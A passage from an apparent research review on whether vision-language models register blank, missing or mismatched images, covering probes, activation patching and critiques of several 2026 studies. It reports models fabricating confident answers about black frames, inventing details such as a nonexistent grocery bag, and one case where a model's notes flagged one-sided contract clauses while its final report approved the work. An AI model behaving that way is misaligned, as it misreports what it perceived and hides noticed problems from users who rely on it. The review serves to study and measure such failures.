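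Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated caution from a bias toward the word "no". They asked language models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room, and then asked whether it was a mistake. A cautious model should switch from "no" to "yes", whereas a model that is only biased toward "no" will give that answer both times. For four of the 16 models tested this way, the bias accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious after correcting for it. A test of blank images should likewise include both "is this image blank?" and "does this image show anything?"

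Researchers also have to decide what counts as a report. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading commercial model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, first with the real scan or photograph and then with a white rectangle of the same size. They told the model it could abstain if the image was missing or unreadable. It never abstained on a real image, and it abstained on only six of the blank ones in one run and four in another. But it mentioned that the image was missing in 35 of its 60 replies to blank images.

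If only abstentions count as reports, the run with six abstentions gives a *d′* of about 1.2 after the usual correction. If mentions count, *d′* would be 2.6 if the model made no such mentions on real images, but 1.5 if it made them on six. A model can look weak or strong at detecting blank images depending on which part of its reply the researchers score. Garcia-Cordero and colleagues recorded both bets and confidence ratings in their patients for a similar reason.

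### When the question changes the model

A forced-choice question can create monitoring as well as reveal it. A model that correctly answers "no image was supplied" may have checked only because it was asked, just as someone asked whether her shoelace is undone will look down and answer correctly even if she hadn't noticed while walking.

Asking models about their evidence changes their behaviour. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) removed part of the input and asked ten models whether the rest was sufficient. Adding this question lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 points among the eight open models. It also changed some answers when the input stayed the same.

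The researchers then restored the missing part to see whether the answer changed. In one task, the models had to name a film's genres from its poster or its plot summary alone. In the median case, they called the evidence insufficient for 12% of the films, and restoring the missing part changed the answer for 78% of those. Yet they had flagged only 14% of all the films whose answers changed. Javadov and colleagues conclude that the models have a usable signal but tend to claim that the evidence is sufficient.

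The 78% from the film results is weaker support for that conclusion than it appears, because restoring the missing part changed the answer for about 70% of all the films, so random flags would have been right about 70% of the time. The medians come from different models and can't be combined exactly, but treating them as one model gives an *H* of about 0.13, an *F* of about 0.09 and a *d′* of only about 0.2. The models did much better on questions about driving scenes with half the camera views removed. The median share of correct flags was 100%, compared with 29% for random flags, and the models caught 59% of the cases where the answer changed. There were only 55 driving questions, but the contrast suggests that the main problem is poor sensitivity on the films and reluctance to report on the driving scenes.

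Another approach is to show a model the same picture with different instructions. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a star or a faint disc onto medical images, most of them chest X-rays. He asked four models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. GPT-4o mentioned the star in nearly all its open descriptions but never while counting ribs. Shin counted an omission only if the same model had reported the same object in the open condition, so the model can't have missed the star because it was unable to make it out. But the open instruction told the models to look for something artificial, so GPT-4o may have noticed the star only then and had nothing to suppress while counting.

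Better evidence of suppression would come from replies to prompts that don't mention the problem. Researchers could check whether a model's descriptions become vaguer on blank images, or whether it mentions the problem while reasoning about something else. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to separate its reasoning from its answer. It identified the problem in its reasoning 41% of the time but in its answer only 18% of the time. That gap could reflect suppression, but GPT-4o had pointed out the problem in 35% of its answers in the original test, which didn't separate the two. The format may have moved many warnings into the reasoning, where a user who reads only the answer would miss them.

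Tests that ask a model to reconsider its answers also need a control with real images. Felizzi and colleagues asked their model whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. On the 56 questions it had answered in both conditions, it changed 52% of its answers to blank images and 63% of its answers to real ones. If they had challenged only the answers to blank images, the changes might have looked like the model realising its mistake. In one case, the model correctly declined to answer, then gave two incompatible readings of a blank image and retracted them, but carried on as before.

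Even the clean result from model A has another possible explanation. Inviting the model to report problems might raise the blankness score of every image, blank or real. If all the scores rise by the same amount, more of them pass the old threshold, so *c* falls while *d′* stays the same. The replies alone can't distinguish this from a lower threshold. Witt, Taylor and colleagues make this objection to studies of human perception in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. If only *c* changes, that is good evidence that the model could already tell the images apart, but not that the invitation left its scores unchanged.

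### Changing the signal itself

Intervening inside the model can avoid some of these problems. The closest existing experiment tests whether a model can detect an idea planted in it, rather than whether it can detect that an image is blank. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image and added a pattern for a concept, such as "dog", to its activations while it answered. The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject a thought, and asked the model what it saw, whether a thought had been injected and, if so, what it was.

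When the question about the injected thought came first, the model never reported one. To find out whether the information was still there, the researchers compared activations from cases where the model leaned towards "yes" with those where it leaned towards "no". They added the difference to a later layer and tested the model on concepts left out of the comparison. The model then reported a thought in 80% of trials, and in 39% it named the right concept without claiming to see it. It raised one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The added pattern was the same for every concept, so the correct names must have come from information already in the model. This is strong evidence of suppressed reporting, at least for that prompt.

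When the question about the image came first, the same intervention raised the false alarm rate to 83%, and the model named thoughts such as "apple" that nobody had planted. A third prompt produced more "yes" answers, but the model hardly ever named the planted concept correctly, and in about half the trials its answer described that concept as part of the image. If Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had counted only "yes" answers, all three interventions would have looked successful.

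A similar experiment on blank images could compare activations from replies with and without a warning, then add the difference to the model's activations while it describes black frames and photographs. If warnings appeared mainly on the black frames, the model must already have had information that distinguished them from the photographs. However, a model is more likely to be right by chance when it says "the image is blank" than when it names a planted concept, so only the false alarms on photographs could rule out chance. This check matters because adding a pattern to a model's activations can make it readier to act without a significant change in sensitivity, as Dong and colleagues found in language models.

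### A missing image is not a brain injury

Comparing models with patients helps in designing tests, but it can mislead about causes. A patient with Anton syndrome has a damaged brain, whereas a model that received no image because an upload failed is working normally and will describe the next photograph as well as ever. A closer human counterpart would be someone who receives a letter saying "see enclosed photograph" and finds no photograph in the envelope, which healthy people easily notice.

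A model that lacks monitoring most likely never acquired it. Stroke patients who are unaware of their blindness or paralysis could see or move for years beforehand, and many become aware of the deficit within weeks. No comparable recovery would give a model a capacity that training never built. For the same reason, theories that attribute patients' unawareness to damage in the system that compares intended and actual movement don't carry over to an undamaged model.

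The model also learned how to report what it sees from text, mostly written by people who could see the pictures they described. A patient who says she can see the room usually believes it, but a model may produce "the mole is dark brown" from its language prior alone, with no misleading internal image behind the description. "I can't see the image" may equally be a learned phrase, which is another reason to check under what conditions the model produces it.

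In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied something closer to an injury by quantizing four language models, which means storing their weights with fewer bits. This saves memory but can degrade a model. The models couldn't reliably say whether they were quantized, although linear probes told the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy just after the first quantized layer. However, the probes had labelled examples of all three versions, while each model had only its own activations to go by.

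Izawa and colleagues also showed the models their own writing, as doctors show patients videos of themselves, but it didn't help consistently. There was little in the writing to notice, since a classifier given only the text identified the version less than 40% of the time, when guessing would get 33%. A video can show a patient's arm staying on the bed, but a fluent description of an invented mole looks much like a description of a real one. So a model that stands by its description after rereading it may have learned nothing new, unless it also checks the input again.

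### Noticing a problem and passing over it

The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui argues that a different clinical term fits some models better. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026), ten models reviewed contracts and other long documents containing contradictions between distant sections. Nine of them found most of the contradictions when one copy read the whole document. When five copies each read only some sections and software combined their work, detection fell by about two thirds or more. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the copies described in their private notes how several clauses combined to favour one side, but the final report listed none of the four contradictions and approved the work.

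Because the notes appear to show recognition of the problem, Fukui calls this anosodiaphoria, the condition of patients who admit a deficit but don't seem to mind it. He describes the term as "a behavioral analogue, not a diagnosis". The evidence of recognition is thin, since noting that a contract is one-sided is different from noting that two clauses contradict each other. He also couldn't measure how often such runs occur, because neither an automated judge nor a search for key phrases identified them reliably.

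The model that Felizzi and colleagues tested is a clearer example with images. In 29 of the 35 replies that mentioned the missing image, it gave a confident answer anyway. Neither missing monitoring nor suppressed reporting describes those replies well, because the model did report that the image was missing. The confident answers don't necessarily show indifference to the missing image, since the model had consistently answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly without it in earlier tests. A reply such as "I can't see the scan, but the answer is C" could therefore be both honest and well founded. A reply that called the image blank and then described the borders of the lesion would be harder to defend.

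## Do a model's internal states register that the image is blank?

A model can suppress a report that an image is blank only if its internal states register the blankness. Checking for this requires the model's activations and the probability it gives to every possible next word, but commercial interfaces reveal at most a few of those probabilities. Hong and Quan therefore used nine open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

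Each model received 1,000 questions. 350 were about whether an object was present, 250 were about where things were, 150 were about how many there were, and 250 required outside knowledge. Each question came with four pictures in turn: the real photograph, a black frame, random noise, and an unrelated photograph that showed none of the objects in the question. The main results are for the black frame and cover 9,000 cases, each combining one model with one question.

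### Three measurements on a black frame

The first measurement is whether a black frame makes the model more inclined to say that the picture is black. The model doesn't have to write anything for this. The researchers take a fixed statement, such as "The image is completely black", and compute how likely the model would be to write it. If *S(a | image)* is the average log probability of the tokens in statement *a*, then

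*gain = S(a | black frame) − S(a | photograph)*.

Hong and Quan calculate this for six statements and keep the largest gain. They count the black frame as registered if the gain is above 1.5, which means each token of the statement became about 4.5 times as likely on average. The gain is relative, so a statement can become thousands of times more likely and the model would still almost never write it.

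The second measurement is whether the black frame changes the answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities with the photograph, *P*, are from those with the black frame, *Q*:

*D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) ÷ Q(x)]*.

Suppose a model that sees the photograph gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. If the black frame changes the probabilities to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. If it changes them to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 1.15. Hong and Quan average the divergence over the 30% of tokens where it is largest, and take a result above 1.0 to mean that the answer depends on the image.

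The third measurement is whether the reply commits to an answer or refuses. A language model judged this for each reply, and it was right on about 95% of the 200 replies checked by hand. Together, the three measurements sort every case into one of four modes.

| Mode | Does a statement gain likelihood? | Do the answer's probabilities change? | Reply | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
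| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Commits to an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

In an example of visual sycophancy, Pixtral-12B was given a black image and answered that some fruit had probably come from a grocery store, citing a grocery bag that wasn't in the image. In an example of a language shortcut, Llama 3.2 11B described the financial company Fidelity in much the same words whatever the image showed, which is reasonable because describing what the company does doesn't require an image.

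"Sycophancy" is a misleading name, because none of the measurements tests whether the model is trying to please anyone. They show that the black frame affected the model's internal states and changed the probabilities, but that the model answered anyway. Suppressed reporting would produce this pattern, but so would missing monitoring, if blackness altered the choice of words without the model treating it as a reason not to answer.

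The overall rate of fabrication is higher than 28.1%. Averaged over the nine models, 46.6% of replies to a black frame committed to an answer, and those outside the 28.1% fell into the first two modes, which are assigned without regard to the reply. The share of visual sycophancy depends on the threshold for the KL divergence, and falls from 35.8% to 14.7% when the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 2.0. Some of the replies counted as fabrications are also true. When asked about a black frame, LLaVA-NeXT-7B said there were no skis in the image, and the judge marked this as a failure.

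### Similar traces, opposite replies

The averages hide very large differences between models.

| Model | Average gain | Perceptual blindness | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.32 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.97 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.17 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.85 | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
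| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.24 | 0.0% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.12 | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.02 | 0.0% | 29.7% | 4.3% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.64 | 1.6% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| Molmo2-4B | 1.58 | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% |

Pixtral's low refusal rate doesn't seem to be due to an unusually faint trace. LLaVA-NeXT has almost the same average gain, about a twentyfold increase per token in both models, and it refused eight times as often. Among Pixtral and the two Qwen3-VL models alone, a stronger trace does go with more warnings. The gains aren't strictly comparable between models, which differ in how readily they write any given sentence.

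Pixtral also rarely explained its refusals. It refused 8.1% of the time when shown black frames, but only 2 of its 1,000 replies acknowledged that the image was blank. When the picture was random noise, its refusal rate rose to 42.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the opposite pattern, refusing 46.9% of the time for black frames and 24.8% for noise. If these models had a general sense of having nothing to look at, their refusal rates for the two kinds of picture should have been more similar.

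A model that refuses to answer about black frames may still fail to check whether a picture fits the question. Qwen3-VL-32B committed to an answer on only 1.1% of black frames, but in 14.3% of cases with an unrelated photograph, it described things that the question implied and the photograph didn't contain.

The rates also depend on the questions. Ahmed and colleagues gave some of the same models black images with questions from ten other sources, including medical scans and documents. Pixtral answered as if it could see 88.4% of the time, close to Hong and Quan's 91.0%. But Llama 3.2 11B did so 86.1% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 73.9%, compared with 45.8% for both in the earlier study. Ahmed and colleagues' judge tends to overcount such replies, which may explain part of the gap.

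### Size and generation

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more often. They compared two sizes in each of two model families, and only the Llama 3.2 results clearly support this conclusion. The 11-billion-parameter model committed to an answer on 45.8% of black frames, and the 90-billion-parameter model did so on 76.4%.

In the Qwen2.5-VL family, visual sycophancy rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter model, but the total rate of committing to an answer fell from 45.8% to 40.4%. Visual sycophancy could rise while the total fell because the larger model's answers changed more when the photograph was replaced, so fabrications that would have counted as language shortcuts in the small model counted as visual sycophancy in the large one. With random noise, the larger model committed to an answer only 9.4%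 of the time, compared with 67.9% for the smaller one. The larger model also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so size wasn't the only difference.

The change between generations is much clearer. Qwen3-VL-8B is about as large as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it committed to an answer on only 4.7% of black frames. Its accuracy on the real photographs was only three points higher, so better perception is an unlikely explanation. Hong and Quan suspect a change in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond, but they call this a hypothesis because the two generations differ in other ways too. Their own two attempts to train the problem out of Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed.

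### A correction that reversed the main finding

Earlier versions of the paper reported much more alarming results. The first abstract, which covered seven models, reported visual sycophancy in 69.6% of cases and no robust refusals. It presented this as a sign that training had systematically suppressed honest admissions of uncertainty.

The error was in how the researchers separated fabrications from refusals. They compared the likelihood of the model's own reply with that of the best fixed statement about a blank image, and counted the case as sycophancy if the reply was likelier. They assumed that any reply to a black frame was a fabrication, so they also counted refusals such as "The image you provided is completely black" as sycophancy. A model nearly always assigns a higher likelihood to its own wording than to a sentence somebody else wrote, so almost every case was bound to count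 as sycophancy. Of the 6,828 cases that reached this stage, 6,827 were labelled as sycophancy, including 4,299 refusals.

The latest version classifies cases by the content of the reply. With no experiments rerun, visual sycophancy falls from 75.9% to 28.1% and robust refusal rises from zero to 47.8%. The old rule failed badly on Qwen3-VL-32B, classifying 98.9% of its cases as sycophancy. More accurate models now show less sycophancy (a correlation of −0.65 across the nine models), whereas the earlier version reported that they showed more. Hong and Quan disclose these changes and withdraw the claim that models have lost the ability to refuse.

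### What human readers could see

Two people from outside computer science read 150 of the cases. They saw the photograph, the black frame, the question and both replies, but not the measurements or the model's name. They marked whether the reply to the black frame gave any sign of a problem, whether its answer differed from the one given for the photograph, and how directly it answered.

They agreed with each other on at least 90% of the cases for every question. They found an acknowledgement of the problem in 96% of the robust refusals, 34% of the language shortcuts, 19% of the visual sycophancy cases and none of the perceptual blindness cases. Some replies classed as language shortcuts therefore did warn the user.

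If we pair a case where the readers saw an acknowledgement with one where they didn't, the first has the higher gain in likelihood 88.5% of the time. Some of this is expected, because the gain measures how much more likely a model is to write such an acknowledgement. The figure also pools cases from nine models, including Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, so it could be high because of differences between models, even if the gain doesn't predict acknowledgements within any one model.

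In 20 of the 25 visual sycophancy cases on which the readers agreed, the model gave a direct answer with no hint that the picture was blank. Someone reading only the reply could not have known that the black frame had affected the model. The sample is small, but this result is a good reason to look at more than the text.

### What a probe can learn from a black frame

Hong and Quan also fitted linear probes to the activations at each layer to tell black frames from photographs. The probes' peak accuracy on held-out cases was at least 99% in every model, including Molmo2, which accounts for 86% of the cases labelled as perceptual blindness. Molmo2's activations evidently contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but that information barely affects how likely the model is to say that the picture is black.

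A result of 99% is not strong evidence that models know when they can't see, because a simple check of pixel brightness can do about as well. Miah and colleagues built a filter that looks only at pixels and flags an image if its brightness hardly varies. The filter caught all 4,751 black images in their collection and wrongly flagged 120 of the 14,253 real ones, mostly pictures with very low contrast. It was right 99.4% of the time, without any access to a vision-language model.

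A model computes its activations from the pixels, so a large difference in the pixels will normally produce a difference in the activations. A probe will detect that difference unless the network erases it. The probe might be responding to darkness, to the sameness of the patches or to the lack of edges, none of which requires the model to represent anything like "I cannot see what I was asked about".

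Hong and Quan offer two controls. They first replaced the black frame with random noise, and the probes again reached 99%. They argue that noise has natural low-level statistics, so the probes can't be relying on those. But noise is very easy to recognise from its pixels, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in a photograph and are unrelated in random noise. This control rules out darkness as the only cue, but not pixel statistics in general.

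The other control used only real photographs, with labels assigned at random. The probes then did no better than chance, and their accuracy didn't exceed 53% at any layer of the three models tested. This shows that probes don't succeed on just any two groups of activations. The control can't tell us which of the many differences between a black frame and a photograph the successful probes detected.

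A more demanding test would be to train a probe to tell black frames from photographs, then try it on other images. If the model represents a lack of visible content, the probe should also flag a white frame, a grey one and random noise. It should not flag a night-time photograph with one legible neon sign, even though most of that picture is black.

### Describing black and admitting ignorance

The gain in likelihood is stronger evidence against the pixel objection than the probe is, because it comes from the model's own output probabilities. When "The image is completely black" becomes much more likely, the model has connected the pixels with the right words, which requires more than measuring brightness.

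However, a picture can also show something black. A model that describes a black frame as black may be reporting a color, as it does when it describes a red wall as red. Concluding that the question about the mole can't be answered is a further step.

Hong and Quan's six statements include both kinds, so their results offer some evidence on that step. When they repeated the sorting with one statement at a time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "The image is completely black" alone reproduced 99.8% of the original labels. "I cannot determine the answer from this image" reproduced only 3.8%, because in 96.3% of cases it didn't gain enough likelihood to pass the threshold. So the black frame made the model more likely to describe the image as black, but not much more likely to say that it couldn't answer.

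A statement can remain unlikely under a model even when the model acts on what it says. Qwen3-VL-8B refused to answer on nearly all black frames, yet the statement about being unable to determine the answer also failed to pass the threshold in 81.3% of its cases. The model probably tends to explain its refusals by saying that the image is black. Failing the threshold on this statement therefore doesn't establish that a model registers a black picture but not its own inability to answer.

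### Pictures that don't match the question

Researchers can use an unrelated image instead of a blank one, so that the problem can't be detected from the pixels alone. A chest X-ray, for example, is relevant to a question about lungs but not to one about an invoice.

Miah and colleagues fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations to detect whether a picture matches the question, and tested it on 11,161 pairs of a question and a real picture. Its AUROC was 0.903, meaning that it ranked a matching pair and a mismatched pair correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At another layer, the AUROC was 0.813 overall and only 0.753 when the wrong picture came from the same field as the right one, such as another chest X-ray.

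Ahmed and colleagues obtained similar results for the same model. Their probes separated valid images from invalid ones with an AUROC between about 0.85 and 0.93. A third of the invalid images were blank (all black), and the rest were wrong photographs. If the probes separated the black images perfectly, the AUROC for the wrong photographs alone would be between about 0.78 and 0.90.

These results are less impressive than 99%, but they are a better test of whether a model registers that it lacks the evidence it needs. Even so, a probe could succeed just by detecting that the picture and text are about broadly different topics. SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, reached 0.870 on much the same task without using Qwen's activations. Detecting a topic mismatch would not help with the blurred photograph of a mole, which is on topic but doesn't show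 the border.

### Why none of this covers a missing image

All these tests supplied an image, so success on black frames isn't evidence about how models handle missing images. When an upload fails, there are no uniform patches for a probe to detect, and "The image is completely black" would be false.

Miah and colleagues avoid the problem by having the software substitute a black picture whenever an image fails to load. The pixel filter then detects the black picture, and the system refuses to answer. This is a sensible safeguard, but ordinary code detects the failure, so the vision-language model doesn't have to.

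In their corrected paper, Hong and Quan claim only that their probes show the model registers the blank image, not that it encodes or uses the evidence relevant to its task. They call a black frame an extreme stimulus and accept that some questions can legitimately be answered without the picture. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) supports their caution about use. It found that the middle layers of three models often favoured the right answer when the final answer was wrong, yet transplanting activations at those layers almost never changed the outcome.

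### Can activations show that an answer ignores the image?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues removed the image altogether, but they wanted to know whether a model's activations when it does have the image reveal that its answer doesn't depend on the image.

The answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers labelled examples indirectly. They asked each question with the image and again without it. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't see an image or couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside cases where the model answered both times but the answers or the wording differed.

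The labels are only a rough guide. A model may use an X-ray to conclude that the lungs are clear, then give the same answer without the X-ray because most lungs are clear. The first answer would be labeled mirage-like even though it was based on the image.

A probe might also learn to recognise types of question instead of reliance on the image. To prevent this, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question in four ways without changing its meaning. When at least one version led to a mirage-like reply and another to a non-mirage-like one, they kept one of each as a pair. Both replies in a pair therefore answer the same question about the same image, worded differently. This left 164 examples for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 738 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

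In these pairs, a light rewording changed whether the model objected to the missing image, even though neither version came with an image. A model that reliably checked its input would have objected both times.

The team trained two main types of probe on these pairs. One used the activations from the reply with the image, and the other used the difference between those activations and the ones from the run without the image. The team also trained a simple text classifier on only the words of the reply. In this table, chance is 50%.

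| Model | Benchmark | Words of the reply | Activations with the image | Difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

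Ben-Levi and colleagues say the difference probes recover the signal most cleanly, but the two types of probe have very different information. The run without the image decided the label. Ahmed and colleagues, who ran the released code, say each run includes the model's own answer and the probe averages the activations over the text.

A difference probe can score highly just by detecting whether the two replies say the same thing, which is how the researchers assigned the labels. If the model describes a mole in both runs, the texts are nearly the same, so the difference between their activations is small. If it instead writes "no image was provided" in the second run, the texts differ and so do the activations. Ahmed and colleagues removed this shortcut with a variant that puts the same answer into both runs, but they used it to predict whether the image was valid, not whether the reply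 was a mirage.

The difference probe also compares activations from two runs, while a model answering a user has activations from only one. The single-run figures are therefore the relevant ones for whether a model could notice its own reliance on text. They are modest, and for Qwen, two of the three are within eight points of chance.

Probes on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did somewhat better, with up to 81% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. But for these probes, the team reported the best test result among all the heads and layers. On a test of 100 examples, the best of 1,000 useless heads should score about 66% by luck. The team averaged over several test sets, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

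The comparison with the text classifier is also less decisive than it looks. Ben-Levi and colleagues state that their single-run probes beat it for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but their appendix reports an exception. On MedXpertQA, a probe on one part of Ovis scored 63.3%, while the text classifier scored 66.7%. That benchmark had only 18 paired examples for Ovis, too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

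### Text-driven answers and false internal images

The probes worked best on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues use this to support their idea that some mirages come straight from the text and others from a false internal picture, which they suggest a model constructs only when the text contains too little information. If VQA-RAD mirages come mostly from false pictures and the other benchmarks mix the two sources, a single probe would work better on VQA-RAD.

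They offer two pieces of support. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirage-like replies, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's text helps a model towards the correct answer *a\**:

*PHI = log p(a\* | question) − log p(a\* | "What is the answer?")*.

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. The average was 0.30 on MedXpertQA. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, which means the text made the correct answer less likely.

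A low score doesn't imply an internal picture, though, because the formula depends only on the correct answer. If the words "chest X-ray" lead a model to predict pneumonia and the patient is healthy, the score will be low, even though the model's answer may have come entirely from the text.

One of the team's own experiments also counts against the theory that a mixture of two mechanisms confuses the probes. If the theory is right, training the probes only on questions that need the image should help, but accuracy on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA stayed between 58% and 61%. The team replies that the questions a person needs the image for may not be the ones a model needs it for. That is plausible, but then the judgments by GPT-5-mini can't strongly support the theory either.

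Other differences between the benchmarks might explain the results just as well. VQA-RAD has free-form and yes-or-no questions, while the other two are multiple-choice. The team also found no sign of mirage behaviour in the vision encoder or the projector, so any false picture would have to arise in the language model's layers.

Ben-Levi and colleagues write in the abstract that their results "expose two distinct regimes", and the version they presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 has the subtitle *Selective Construction of False Images in Vision Language Model Inference*. In the limitations section, they more cautiously call the two-part account a hypothesis. The missing causal test would be to find the activations that supposedly encode the false picture and remove them while the model answers. Removing them should change an answer that came from an imagined X-ray but not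 one that came straight from the text.

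## Can a model read and use such an internal signal?

A probe that detects blank images belongs to the researcher, and the model's later layers have their own weights, which may not pick up the same pattern. Suppose a layer begins by multiplying the activation vector *h* by a matrix of weights *W*, and a blank image adds a fixed vector *v* to *h*. The layer then computes

*W(h + v) = Wh + Wv*.

If *Wv* is zero, the added vector has no effect on that layer, even though a probe could find it every time. A layer may also detect the pattern but use it only to choose a word such as "black", not to decide whether to answer.

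A simple output bias can also hide information. A model strongly biased towards "yes" will say "yes" to many questions even when its activations favour "no". *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that if correcting for such a bias recovers the right answers, the gap between the probe and the output isn't evidence of a deeper failure.

### Patching and ablation

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, such as a photograph, and save its activations. They then run it on another input, such as a black frame, and replace some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers as it did for the photograph, the saved activations carried information that it uses. The first run is called the donor. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025)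 notes that methodological work on patching has stressed the choice of donor and the need for controls.

In ablation, researchers remove a signal by setting it to zero or subtracting it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the signal, or it may have found the same information elsewhere. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting the vector for a concept made models mention the concept less often, but the internal score for its name rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to the models compensating for the loss by relying more on the image, which was still there.

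### Correct answers in the middle layers

Hong and Quan limited their claims about black frames partly because of Zhang's patching study, *Encoded but Disconnected*. Zhang examined errors by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE's questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Zhang mainly used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns a model's final activations into word probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. This roughly shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. In 68% to 91% of the errors, at least one middle layer favoured the right answer.

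That is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because there were only two possible answers and between 12 and 21 layers in which to find the right one. The middle layers also favoured "yes" 95% to 100% of the time when a model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" less than 5% of the time when it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that leaned towards "yes" whatever the photograph showed would produce the same pattern.

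Zhang then patched in activations from questions the model had answered correctly. Replacing the activations at a whole layer corrected at most one answer in about 50 in any of the three models. Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the right answer but that this encoding has no causal effect on the output.

The choice of donor makes that conclusion doubtful. To avoid transplanting a correct answer, Zhang used only donors whose correct answer was the opposite of the one needed. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and the model wrongly says that it doesn't. The donor must be a question to which the model correctly answered "no". Copying its activations pushes the model towards "no", which it was already saying, so the test would find few corrections even if those activations completely determined the answer.

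The only exception was an attention head in InternVL3. Patching it corrected 13 of 50 answers in the first sample and 16 of 50 in a second. In the second sample, filling the head with random numbers corrected 7 answers and filling it with zeros corrected 5, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from information from the donor.

Zhang also patched only one position in the sequence at a time, such as the last image token or the last token of the question. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can greatly affect the result. They showed models pictures with altered colours, such as a blue banana, and patched in activations from the ordinary yellow version at a layer partway through the model. Patching the last position changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in at most 1% of cases,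 while patching every position changed it in 60% to 84%.

The higher figure was almost guaranteed, because a model with every position replaced is just finishing its computation for the yellow banana. Comparing token types is more informative. Patching only the image tokens produced at least 70% as many changes as patching everything, and nearly as many in most models, while patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. At that depth, the colour was still stored in the image tokens, and later layers must have read it from there.

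*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* found that patching the last position in Qwen2.5-VL-3B had little effect in the early and middle layers, began to shift the answer around layer 21 of 36, and had its largest effect at the end. Zhang's negative result could therefore be due to the choice of donors and positions, and doesn't show that models fail to use what their middle layers contain.

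Models can still fail to use what they encode. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared models' activations for a blue banana and a real yellow one. The activations differed about as much when the models wrongly called the blue banana yellow as when they answered correctly, and probes identified the colour with nearly the same confidence in both cases. The colour information had reached the language model, but the answer still followed the language prior. The researchers also report that the final gap between the scores for the two colours predicts which models succeed, but that gap is largely the answer itself, so it can't explain why the models followed the prior.

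### How many errors involve unused evidence?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 pictures. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the image tokens contained evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. They found both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

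A probe can guess correctly without finding any real evidence, so the team also calculated a lower bound. They made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measured how often the probe then found nothing. The bound is

*1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) ÷ (share with none found after obscuring the object)*.

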